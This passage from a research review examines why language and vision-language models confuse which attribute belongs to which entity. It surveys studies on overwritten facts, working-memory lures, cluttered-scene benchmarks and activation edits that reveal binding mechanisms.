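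*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) separates some of these factors statistically. It gives GPT-4o mini a list of rules, each of which says to replace one word with another wherever it occurs in a meaningless text, so the list of rules is also a list of word pairs. From 2,958 requests, Kutomanov estimated the effects of the number of rules, the length of the text, the position of each word, the share of words to replace and the place of each rule in the list. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95 percent accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing, so even a single model's capacity depends on how much it must use the pairs.

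How often a model recalls one pair also does not determine how often it recalls all the pairs a task requires. A model that recalls each of eight pairs 95 percent of the time can get all eight right anywhere from 60 percent of the time, if its errors never coincide, to 95 percent, if they always do. If the errors are independent, the figure is 66 percent.

### Facts that are overwritten

In the tests so far, each entity keeps the same attribute throughout. In a patient's chart or a long conversation, attributes change and the old values remain in the text. A model may then answer with an old value for the right entity, whereas in a conjunction error it answers with another entity's attribute. Both errors raise the question of whether the model has lost the correct value or failed to select it.

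Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a randomly ordered stream of values for 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", and asked for the last value of every key. Each key received between 3 and 400 values. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, in models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters. When there were few updates, wrong answers were mostly the values just before the last one. As the number of updates grew, they came from further back, and eventually many were values that had never appeared.

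To rule out the length of the text as the cause, Wang and Sun kept the number of keys and updates fixed and varied how many of the keys the model had to track and report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two keys and scored below 5 percent with 46, which shows that length is not the whole explanation. Wang and Sun conclude that interference limits recall independently of length. But each key has the same number of old values in both conditions, so interference from old values has not increased. The model does have more keys to track and more answers to write, so the limit may be in tracking or reporting many keys at once.

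Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *When Context Changes*. They asked about a single variable and compared texts of the same length with and without overwritten values. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect without overwritten values, but its accuracy fell as their number grew. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable and two were other values from the text, so the model almost never confused one variable with another.

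Conjunction errors do appear when another variable competes more strongly. In dialogues about a person's preferences, Guo and colleagues placed the latest statement about a different preference two turns before the question and the correct value much earlier. Qwen2.5-7B then gave an old value of the preference in question 16 percent of the time, and a value of the other preference about equally often. When the dialogue also repeated the old value near the question, at least three-quarters of all answers were old values.

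Multiple-choice tests can understate how often models answer with old values. On another test of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate with free-form and multiple-choice answers, but old preferences made up 82 percent of its wrong free-form answers and 29 percent of its wrong multiple-choice answers.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) found that language models recall a key's first value better than its last after many updates. The study asked 39 models for one or the other after the same stream of updates. With three values per key, average accuracy was 94 percent for both. With 300 values, it was 25 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the last. If models simply ran out of room for values, the two should be about equally hard to recall. Every model did better overall on first values, and scores on the two questions were only weakly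 correlated across models (0.21). Only about 1 percent of the errors were values of a different key.

The gap varies greatly between models. On a score that combines accuracy at all loads and has a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 got 186 for first values and 22 for last values. Claude Opus 4.5 got 178 and 170, so a transformer need not have a strong bias towards early values.

The two studies' results conflict on whether larger models are better at recalling the last value. Wang and Sun found that they were, while Chattaraj and Raj found that size predicted recall of the first value but not of the last. Chattaraj and Raj relied on guesses about the sizes of commercial models, and assigned 2.5 trillion parameters to each of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Wang and Sun's result is more credible because they limited their regression to open models, whose sizes are known.

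When Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget each key's old values, accuracy improved by less than ten points at 100 updates, and errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange worked much better. It consisted of a question about the current values, an invented answer, and a message announcing a new task. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate at 150 updates as it normally was at 30 to 45. Since the old values were all still in the text, the improvement suggests that the model has trouble selecting the right value. This is not proof, because the final updates came after the fake exchange and the model may have encoded them differently.

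### Competition between items in a stream

Psychologists often measure working memory with the N-back test, in which a person sees a stream of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. The test requires binding letters to positions. A "lure" is a letter that doesn't match the one N places back but does match one next to it. Accepting a lure resembles a conjunction error, because it assigns a letter to another letter's position.

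Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave the test to 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Their median sensitivity, which is 0 at chance, fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6. At N = 2, the median model accepted 79 percent of lures from neighbouring positions but only 4 percent of other non-matching letters.

The transformer architecture does not impose this limit. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to solve working-memory tasks perfectly. They found that pretrained models represent several items in an entangled form and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to recall the right one.

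Gong compared two explanations by intervening on the models. The first was that attention is spread too widely over neighbouring letters, but sharpening it raised sensitivity by a median of only 0.05. The second was that the content of other letters corrupts the decision. To test this, Gong removed half of the information about letter identity from every earlier position except the target. This raised sensitivity by a median of 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and load. Removing an equally large random part of the activations had no effect.

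With the competing letters suppressed, Qwen2.5-14B did better at N = 3 than it normally did at N = 2. The suppression left the target's own activations unchanged, so at least for this task, much of the decline with load must be an access failure, caused by competition when the model reads out the answer. The method is not a practical fix, because the experimenter has to know which letter is the target.

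Attention seems to matter more when facts are overwritten. Guo and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, old values received on average 19 percentage points more of its attention than when it answered correctly. Redirecting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors in several model families. An access failure can therefore occur because the model attends to the wrong place or because other content interferes after it attends to the right one.

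### Facts that change through events

Some tests never state the current facts, so the model has to work them out from a series of events. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) described seven boxes and their contents, then gave instructions to put objects in, remove them or move them. The model then had to name what was in one box.

The models do not seem to update a list of all the boxes after each instruction, as a reader could. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of CodeLlama-13B at the last token. Probes for whether an object was in the queried box were right nearly 90 percent of the time, where chance is 50. Probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30 percent of the time on objects that the text had mentioned. The model apparently gathers the information about a box only once it knows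 that the question is about that box. This suggests that adding boxes need not use up the capacity of any single activation, although linear probes could have missed information stored in another form.

When an object leaves a box, the models also take a shortcut by marking the object as removed without binding the removal to the box. This causes no errors in the original test because each object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three new kinds of example in which the shortcut gives a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out.

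| Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each have a pill; the text says to remove the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text says to remove the peach from Box 1 and then put it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

In the first two cases, erasing the mark at the object's token restored the missing object in about 60 to 75 percent of the failures. These binding failures do not depend on a heavy load, and a test that only increased the number of boxes, with each object still unique, would miss them.

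Small models look better when tested on more natural text. For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories in which characters carry up to four objects between up to four places. They counted a model as correct if it gave the object's final location a higher probability than an incorrect location. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose steadily from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion.

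This result is compatible with the flat k* of the same family. The stories involve at most four objects, and a model can improve at these light loads without any change in k*, the load at which its recall falls halfway. The larger Pythia models may therefore be better at keeping track of entities even with a flat k*.

Drożdż and Heilbron also tested people, whose accuracy on open questions fell from 87 percent with one stationary object to 65 percent with three moving ones. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, scored near the maximum throughout. The comparison favours the models, because people had 40 seconds to read the story and then answered from memory, while a model can attend to the whole text as it answers.

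### Frontier models

The strongest models do not have the same limits as small open models. Guo and colleagues found that when the text contained 256 old values of a variable, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

Newer models still often failed on a harder task, a log of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, where each result depended on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named the current contents of a slot in 9 of 40 cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18 of 40. Nine of Claude's other answers were cut off by the length limit. When the text gave the final state directly, both models were right in all 40 cases. Both versions of the task had 16 slots, so the difficulty was in working through the history, and the failures do not show that 16 pairs are too many to keep apart.

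These results cover OpenAI's previous generation of models. OpenAI's announcement of its newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes scores on a test that places eight near-identical requests and their answers in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce a particular answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent on those of up to a million, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent. The eight small models that Ravulapalli and Chadha tested with eight pairs recalled at most 31 percent after 256 tokens of filler, although the task was different and those models could not reason before answering. Eight items are too few to reduce GPT-6 Astra's accuracy to 50 percent, so its K50 remains unknown.

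## Tests of vision-language models on scenes with many similar objects

Conjunction errors on images can also come from poor vision or from attending to the wrong part of the image, because a model has to make out each object and find the one in question before it can report the right attribute. A text list states every pair in words.

The first tests, in 2022, used CLIP and similar image-text matching models. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024; first version 2022) found that CLIP often fails to attach attributes to the right objects when a scene has several. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 sets of two images and two captions, and the two captions in each set use the same words in a different order. A model passes a set if it scores both correct pairings above both wrong ones, which random scores would do one time in six. CLIP passed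 8 percent of the sets and people passed 85.5 percent. A model can score below chance because it fails every set in which it prefers one image whatever the caption. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, asked models to choose between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP was right 62 percent of the time and a similar model, BLIP, 88 percent, where chance is 50. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that models match captions to images almost as well when the words of the captions are shuffled, so training on this matching task gives a model little reason to learn which adjective goes with which noun.

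Scores have since risen. *Test-Time Matching* reports that GPT-4.1 was the first model to exceed the human score on Winoground, although it needed a metric that judges each set as a whole and a step that overfits the model to its own matches. The comparison favours the model, because the human raters saw only one image and one caption at a time. Winoground also tests more than binding. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5 percent of the sets needed complex reasoning and 12.5 percent had unusual wording. Image generators have improved too. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports a winning 2022 bet that they would master descriptions such as a red sphere on a blue cube by June 2025. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes CLIP's failure to how it matches images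 to captions, not to either encoder alone, as a later section discusses.

### Search and counting

Campbell and colleagues gave GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 a version of the search task that Treisman and Gelade had used with people. Each image contained 4 to 50 distractors, and half the images contained a target, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. When the target was a green circle among red circles, all four models were right every time, however many circles there were. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90 percent of the time with five objects and much less often with more.

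The number of objects alone therefore does not cause the errors. But the easy search requires only colour vision, while the hard one also requires telling an L from a T, so the errors could come from poor shape vision rather than a failure of binding. A search for a green L among green Ts would separate the two explanations, but the easy searches all relied on colour. Accuracy also declined in a version with three-dimensional spheres and cubes, which should be easier to tell apart than letters. This makes poor shape vision less likely but does not rule it out.

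In the counting task, the multimodal models saw images of 1 to 20 objects. Their accuracy was very high up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six. Four image generators showed a similar limit when asked to draw between 1 and 10 animals or items of food. The multimodal models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, because similar objects rely more on the same representations.

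Identical objects cannot produce a conjunction error of colour and shape, because swapping the colours of two red squares changes nothing. When a model fails on identical objects, it has not represented each one as a separate object in its own location. Binding depends on this step, but a model can fail at it without mixing up any attributes.

### Feature triplets

The scene-description task tested interference more directly. The four models had to list every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 three-dimensional ones. Campbell and colleagues counted the feature triplets in each scene, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle.

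Scenes with the same number of objects can contain very different numbers of triplets. If no two objects are identical, the number of triplets is the sum, over all objects, of the number of others that share the object's colour times the number that share its shape. Twelve objects that all differ in both colour and shape form no triplets. Twelve objects with four shapes in each of three colours form 12 × 3 × 2 = 72, because every object shares its colour with three others and its shape with two.

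Errors rose with both the number of triplets and the number of objects. Image generators also made more mistakes on descriptions with more triplets. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of interference between particular objects explains performance better than the number of objects does.

This result counts against the simplest account of binding failure, in which a model records only how many times each feature appears. Such a model would do worst on the scene of twelve objects with no triplets, because twelve colours and twelve shapes can be paired in 479 million ways. By comparison, fewer than 10,000 sets of objects have the same feature counts as the scene with 72 triplets. The effect fits better with the similarity theories described earlier, in which a cue for the green triangle also partly matches the green X and the yellow triangle.

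However, the error measure is the edit distance between the true list and the model's list, so a missing object or a misread colour adds to it just as a conjunction error does. Campbell and colleagues varied the number of triplets by varying how many colours and shapes a scene contained, so scenes with many triplets also had more lookalikes. Because models counted lookalikes poorly in the counting task, some of the extra errors in these scenes may be omissions.

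### Analogies and the argument for a compositional code

In the last task, the models were given a pair of objects and had to pick which of two other pairs had the same relations, for example the same shape but different colours. The three pairs appeared either together in one image or each in its own image. Using separate images raised GPT-4v's accuracy on the analogies from 91 to 99 percent, and its accuracy in listing all the objects' features from 85 to 100 percent. GPT-4o and Claude were already at 99 and 100 percent on the analogies.

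Gemini Ultra scored 56 percent with one image and 60 percent with three, where chance is 50 percent. It listed all the features perfectly in both conditions, so it probably had trouble with the relations rather than with binding. Gemini and GPT-4o were also better at listing every feature in the single image (100 and 97 percent) than at naming one feature of a specified object (81 and 86 percent). If the models had failed to pair features with objects, listing every feature should have been at least as hard as naming one, so they seem to have had trouble picking out the specified object.

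Campbell and colleagues take binding errors as a sign of a compositional code, although, as noted earlier, a conjunctive code with too few dimensions can produce them too. Poor vision and poor localisation provide two further ways to get the same errors without a compositional code:

- A model with a dedicated representation for "green L" will still confuse it with "green T" if it sees the letters poorly. The confusion would affect the hard search and leave the search by colour intact.
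- A model that has every pairing right can still report on the wrong object. This should happen more often when there are more objects and when they look alike.

The kind of error could help distinguish between describing the wrong object, recombining features, and poor vision. A model that describes the wrong object repeats a combination from the scene, such as a second green triangle, while one that recombines features can report a yellow X when the scene has none. Poor vision might also turn the yellow triangle into a yellow X, but it should sometimes produce shapes that are absent from the scene, such as a yellow star. Treisman and Schmidt corrected for guessing by comparing errors that recombine features from the scene with errors that include absent features, but an edit distance does not distinguish the two.

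### Photographs with several objects of one kind

The InstaBind-Lite benchmark records which object each wrong answer matches. Xu and colleagues wrote 9,580 questions about its 524 photographs, at four levels:

- What colour is the leftmost car?
- Where is the red car?
- What colour is the car to the right of the red car?
- Is the middle car red?

On average, five open models gave misbinding answers to 19.84 percent of all questions, and two commercial models did so for 7.55 percent. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.8 percent for Gemini-3.5-Flash to 34 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

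Some of these answers would match another object by chance. Suppose a photograph shows five cars of different colours and a model chooses from eight colours. Four of the seven wrong answers are the colours of other cars, so a random wrong answer has a 57 percent chance of counting as misbinding. With three cars, the chance is two in seven, or 29 percent. The average over the benchmark's colour questions is about 36 percent, if the objects in each group all differ in colour. For questions about position, such as where the red car is, almost any wrong answer is the position of another car, so it counts as misbinding.

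The table covers only the 4,261 questions that ask for a colour. It also includes the results when Xu and colleagues cropped the photograph to the target and asked for the colour of the object shown. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Misbinding, full photograph | Misbinding, crop | Misbinding as a share of wrong answers, full photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.3 | 15.2 | 66 |
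| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 | 58 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.6 | 15.6 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.6 | 12.7 | 48 |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.6 | 13.4 | 45 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 8.9 | 10.0 | 34 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.2 | 9.0 | 25 |

When the open models name the wrong colour, it matches another object's colour more often than the 36 percent expected if wrong colours were chosen at random. This is not true of the commercial models. The random baseline is rough because mistakes are not spread evenly over the eight colours; for example, a model is more likely to call a white car silver than green.

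The crops provide a second baseline. A crop may include the edge of a neighbouring object, but it removes most of the competition from other objects, so any remaining misbinding is probably mostly accidental. The two commercial models gave no fewer misbinding answers with the crop than with the full photograph, so the benchmark offers little evidence that they make true conjunction errors on colour questions. The same is true of InternVL3, and the small drop for Qwen2.5-VL is within the margin of error.

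Poor resolution does not seem to explain the large drop for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniCPM. Cropping also enlarges the target, so if resolution were the cause, other wrong answers should have become rarer too. LLaVA-1.5's other wrong answers only fell from 17.8 to 16.7 percent of questions, and MiniCPM's rose slightly. Competition from the other objects, or difficulty finding the right one, is a better explanation. Cropping removes both problems, so this test cannot separate their effects.

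Xu and colleagues also report that about 81 percent of misbinding answers matched an object right next to the target. But 391 of the 529 groups have only three objects, and a wrong object picked at random from a row of three is next to the target two times in three. Over the whole benchmark, chance would give about 60 percent. A question about the car to the right of the red car also mentions a neighbour's colour, so a model that just repeats "red" adds to the count. Models probably confuse neighbours more than other objects, but by much less than the 81 percent suggests. The study measured distance by order in the row, so the result does not show whether physical closeness matters. In word lists, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no preference for neighbours.

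Asking a model to list the objects from left to right before it answers resembles the way people attend to one object at a time. Listing lowered InternVL3's misbinding rate over all questions from 14.0 to 9.7 percent and MiniCPM's from 19.0 to 15.5 percent, and both models became slightly more accurate. The pairings they recovered must have been available from the image. But listing made no real difference to the misbinding rates of the other three open models, and LLaVA-1.5 lost 23 points of accuracy.

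### Cluttered scenes

Groups of three to six objects place little demand on binding. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) tested multimodal models on scenes with an average of 48 other objects of the target's kind. Each of the 3,402 multiple-choice questions identifies one object by a description, such as "the plant whose pot is vertically striped with yellow and white", and asks for an attribute of that object.

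On real photographs, people answered correctly 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent for the best model, GPT-5 with medium reasoning. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 32.0 percent. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of attribute would score 34.3 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.5 and 46.5 percent on photographs but over 70 percent on computer-generated scenes, a gap that Mundra and colleagues could not explain. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

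The low scores reflect both binding and the model's ability to work out which object the question means. Mundra and colleagues therefore replaced the description with a box or outline drawn around the target. Every model they tested this way improved, by 6 to 25.5 points (15.5 on average), and the gain was larger when the original description was more complicated. Finding the target is thus a large part of the difficulty, but even with the target marked, no model scored above about 65 percent.

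The models' errors on different attributes also suggest that they often answered about the wrong object. They failed on 26 percent of questions about a pillow's type but 78 percent about its colour. Pillows in the same room are often of the same type but are more likely to differ in colour, so a model that answers about the wrong pillow can still get the type right.

Cropping images around the target, which enlarges it and leaves fewer similar objects, raised the average accuracy of 13 open models from 39.5 percent to between 48 and 49 percent. The same models average 76 percent on standard benchmarks, so small targets are not the whole problem. Greying out everything outside a window kept the target at its original size, and accuracy still generally rose as the window shrank. However, the window was centred on the target, so greying also helped the models find it. Digitally removing some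 of the similar objects had a comparable effect, which is better evidence that the similar objects themselves lower accuracy.

The benchmark does not record whether a wrong answer describes another object in the scene, so the share of the remaining error due to misbinding is unknown. Some of the error must come from difficulty in recognising patterns and materials.

All seven models tested improved by 1 to 17 points when they first proposed a region of the image and then answered from a crop of it. Prompting them to reason step by step in text had mixed effects.

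Models did not count reliably in any range on the benchmark's 400 counting questions. On average, they gave the exact number 35 percent of the time when the answer was three, 29 percent when it was five and 3 percent when it was seven. A model with four or five memory slots should count three objects almost perfectly, but these questions ask about particular objects among dozens, such as the pillows on one sofa, so the correct answer does not measure how many objects the model has to handle.

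### Training against swapped attributes

In 2022 Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed reducing CLIP's errors by training it on hard negatives, including captions with their words in the wrong order. Their models became better at matching attributes and relations to images. A higher score could mean that a model has learned to bind, or that it has learned what wrong answers usually look like.

Chodavarapu tested the corresponding method on three open multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Idefics2-8B. Each training question had a right answer and two wrong ones, one of them a near miss such as the colour of another object in the photograph. To detect shortcuts, Chodavarapu again compared scores with the photograph to scores with a gray image.

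On colour questions, the training produced no detectable improvement in binding in the two LLaVA models. With the photograph, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 73.3 to 72.4 percent and LLaVA-NeXT's stayed at 79.0. With the gray image, both improved by four or five points, so they had become better only at guessing. Idefics2 also improved at guessing colours, but its overall accuracy with photographs hardly changed.

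Training affected the models differently on spatial questions, such as where a person is relative to a car. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 41.2 to 47.3 percent with the photograph and from 32.4 to 48.0 percent with the gray image. The photograph no longer helped it after training, which is evidence that it had learned a shortcut that doesn't depend on the photograph. LLaVA-NeXT improved from 44.6 to 59.2 percent with the photograph and by less with the gray image, so it had come to rely more on the photograph.

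LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on spatial questions in an independent benchmark also rose, from 62.8 to 85.9 percent, while the other two models gained 3 and 6 points on that benchmark. LLaVA-NeXT's learning partly generalized across spatial relations. After training only on spatial questions whose right answer was "left" or "right", it improved on questions about "above" and "below" from 65.4 to 78.8 percent, about two-thirds of the gain from training on all the spatial questions.

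The hard negatives may not have been necessary. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3 percent overall when Chodavarapu trained it on the right answers alone, and 51.5 percent when the training also penalised the wrong ones.

The near misses also show that a conjunction error is hard to identify from the answer alone. Before training, 17 of LLaVA-NeXT's 22 wrong colour answers were near misses, compared with 29 of 63 when it was shown only gray. This is consistent with conjunction errors, though the numbers are small. But under one wording of the prompt, when Idefics2 got a spatial question wrong, it chose the opposite direction 64 percent of the time with the photograph and 66 percent without it, so this tendency cannot have come from mixing up objects in the picture.

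## Editing activations in language models: how the right entity is found or missed

Editing a model's activations can show which parts of them the model uses to keep entity-attribute pairs separate. This helps narrow down where in the model a pairing went wrong, which can't be determined from the wrong answer alone.

### Labels shared by a name and its attribute

In the country swap described earlier, Feng and Steinhardt found that only the answer for Alice changed. When they copied in the activations for a new name and its country together, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered correctly about the new name, while its answers about the old name were close to chance. Each activation therefore seems to encode its own word and something that links it to its partner.

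The model could link a name to its country by their positions in the text. Models of this kind encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so an experimenter can make attention treat a token as if it were elsewhere. Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions of the two names this way in small steps, and the answers hardly changed. When they did the same with the countries, the model slightly favoured whichever country came later, regardless of who lived there.

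They infer that the model gives each pair a label and stores it at both the entity and the attribute. To answer a question, it looks for the attribute whose label matches the entity's. In the simplest version, the model adds the label to the word's own content:

activation at the entity = f(entity) + b_k

activation at the attribute = g(attribute) + c_k

Here k is the pair's index, and b_k and c_k are its two binding vectors. The vectors can differ as long as the model can match them.

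Nobody can observe a binding vector on its own, but averaging gives the difference between two of them. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at each of the two country positions over 500 samples, then subtracted the first average from the second. The countries varied at random, so their content cancelled out and left c₂ − c₁. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's swaps the binding vectors but leaves the countries in place. If the account is right, the model should now name Bob's city as Alice's.

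Without an edit, the model was right 99 percent of the time about the first person and 100 percent about the second. Exchanging the countries' labels reduced these figures to 0 and 3 percent, and exchanging the names' labels reduced them to 0 and 1 percent. Exchanging both sets of labels brought accuracy back to 97 and 99 percent. This last result is the most convincing, because an edit that merely damaged the activations would not cancel out when repeated on the partner words. Edits with random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97 percent or more.

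The labels also work across tasks. With three pairs, where chance is 33 percent, the model scored 88 percent on the capitals task with labels from that task, 80 percent with labels from a task about fruits and 71 percent with labels from one about coloured shapes. With labels from a task whose attributes were several tokens long, it scored 47 percent. The edits worked better in larger models in both the LLaMA and Pythia families. The labels do not explain all binding, since Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model tied attributes to entities without them.

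### Distance between labels instead of a count of slots

A model with a fixed number of slots should have a fixed set of labels. To see which vectors can serve as labels, Feng and Steinhardt took passages with two pairs and removed the difference between the pairs' labels, which reduced the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA to chance. They then added labels chosen from a plane that contains the model's usual labels for the first, second and third pairs, keeping one label fixed while they moved the other around the plane.

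Accuracy was near the 50 percent expected from guessing between two attributes when the two labels were close together. It was consistently high when they were far apart, even at points that the model had not used as labels itself. Random directions outside this space did not work as labels. The usable labels thus appear to fill a continuous region, with accuracy depending on the distance between the two labels.

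A capacity limit would depend on how far apart labels must be, how widely they can range and how many dimensions they vary in, rather than being a fixed number of pairs. Suppose two labels must be at least a distance δ apart for the model to distinguish them reliably, and labels can range over a length of 3δ in each dimension. A line then has room for four labels, a square for 16 and a cube for 64.

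The experiments used only two or three pairs, far too few to measure how many the space can hold. They also show where an experimenter can put labels, which may be very different from where a model puts them. A model could have room for 64 labels and still place its own close together in a small part of the space.

### Three ways to reach the same entity

A single label per pair no longer explains the models' answers when the lists are longer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested lists of up to 20 groups of entities and found that models combine three kinds of information at the last token of the question. To separate the three kinds, they used pairs of texts like these two lists of people and what they love.

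| Place in the list | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The first text ends by asking what Tim loves, and the second by asking what Ann loves. The experimenters run the model on both. In the first run, they replace the activation at the last token with the one from the second run, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer shows what the copied activation contained:

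- "Jam" means that it contained a place in the list. Ann is second in the second text, and jam is second in the first. This is the positional mechanism.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name in the question, because Ann loves ale in the first text. This is the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the answer of the second text. This is the reflexive mechanism.
- "Tea" means that the edit had no effect.

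The reflexive mechanism's indirect route is useful when the question is reversed to ask who loves tea. The activation at "Tim" cannot hold information about "tea" because that word comes later, so a pointer linking the two has to be stored at "tea". The model can retrieve this pointer and use it to find the name.

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the copied activation might contain the answer itself instead of a pointer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger therefore changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the first text. If the activation contained the answer itself, the model would output "cod". If it contained a pointer, the pointer would have nothing to point to in the first text. The model did not answer "cod" at the layer in question, but it did one layer later.

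In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when the copied place was at the start or end of the list. When the place was in the middle, the mechanism accounted for only about 20 percent of answers. Many of the others matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the place indicated by the edit, so the model had received only an approximate position.

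The other two mechanisms are more precise and take over in the middle of the list. The lexical one dominates when the question asks for the last entity in a group, and the reflexive one when it asks for the first. The same pattern appeared in nine Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In the two models tested on every length from 3 to 20 groups, the positional mechanism got weaker in the middle as the list grew. Lists of two or three pairs have hardly any middle, which may be why Feng and Steinhardt could describe their results with one well-defined label per pair.

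"Position" here means a group's place in the order of groups, so these results do not conflict with the finding that moving a token has little effect. The model seems to compute this order as it processes the text and store it in the activation.

### How well the three mechanisms predict the answers

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger turned this description into a formula that gives every group i in the list a score:

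score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate groups p, l and r respectively. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ(p) is greater when p is near the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each add to the score of only one group. The weights and the width come from fitting the formula to data.

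The data were 8,000 answer distributions, one for each combination of p, l and r in lists of 20 groups. Each distribution was an average over 150 edited runs. The formula's predictions for held-out combinations scored 0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A model that puts all the probability on the group at place p scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for an even spread over all groups.

Most of that failure comes from treating the position as exact. A bell curve over positions, without the lexical and reflexive terms, scored about 0.76 on average. Using all three terms but an exact position scored 0.85.

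The formula predicts how much probability goes to each group, including neighbouring ones, so it covers wrong answers as well as right ones. But it predicts only averages, not which individual questions a model will get wrong. The edits also make the three mechanisms point to different groups, while in an ordinary question they all point to the same one. When the experimenters made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently chose the entity to which both pointed. A blurred position therefore causes a conjunction error only if the sharper signals also fail.

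*Mixing Mechanisms* also tested longer texts by putting filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total. The lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The paper suggests that these two changes together may cause models' well-known difficulty with information in the middle of long texts.

### Fact addresses

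Zhou's fact addresses concern the positional part. Using lists like the one about Alice's apple and Bob's pear, Zhou recorded the activation at the last token for a question about Alice and for one about Bob, then subtracted the first from the second. Zhou averaged this difference over many lists with different names and foods to get a single direction, called the ordinal vector.

The underlying hypothesis is that the activation at the question is a sum,

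h = c + a_p + ε,

where c depends on the text, a_p is the fact address for the p-th fact, and ε is a small remainder. Subtracting two questions about the same text removes c, so the ordinal vector from the first fact to the second should be a₂ − a₁ whatever the list is about. Reversing the order of the two sentences should reverse the vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors from the two orders had cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85, where −1 means exactly opposite directions.

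In the main test, Zhou used new lists of four facts, asked about one person, and added the ordinal vector for another fact once, at one layer. If the address is shared, the model should answer with the other fact's food from the new list. The table shows the percentage of times it did.

| Change to the activation at the question | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector from other lists | 84.1 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
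| Random direction of the same length | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 |
| The model's own activation for the other question | 96.9 | 96.4 | 91.9 |

The last row is a ceiling because the edit replaces the whole activation with the one the model computes when asked about the other fact in the same list. Llama's ceiling is high, so the activation at the question matters about as much in Llama as in the other models. But Llama lacks a single vector that works equally well in every list.

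Zhou also replaced the whole activation with one from a different list. The model then usually answered with the fact at the same position in its own list (80.9 percent of cases in Qwen, 72.0 in Gemma and 51.3 in Llama) and rarely with the other list's food. At this layer, the activation mostly indicates which fact to read, and the content comes from the text.

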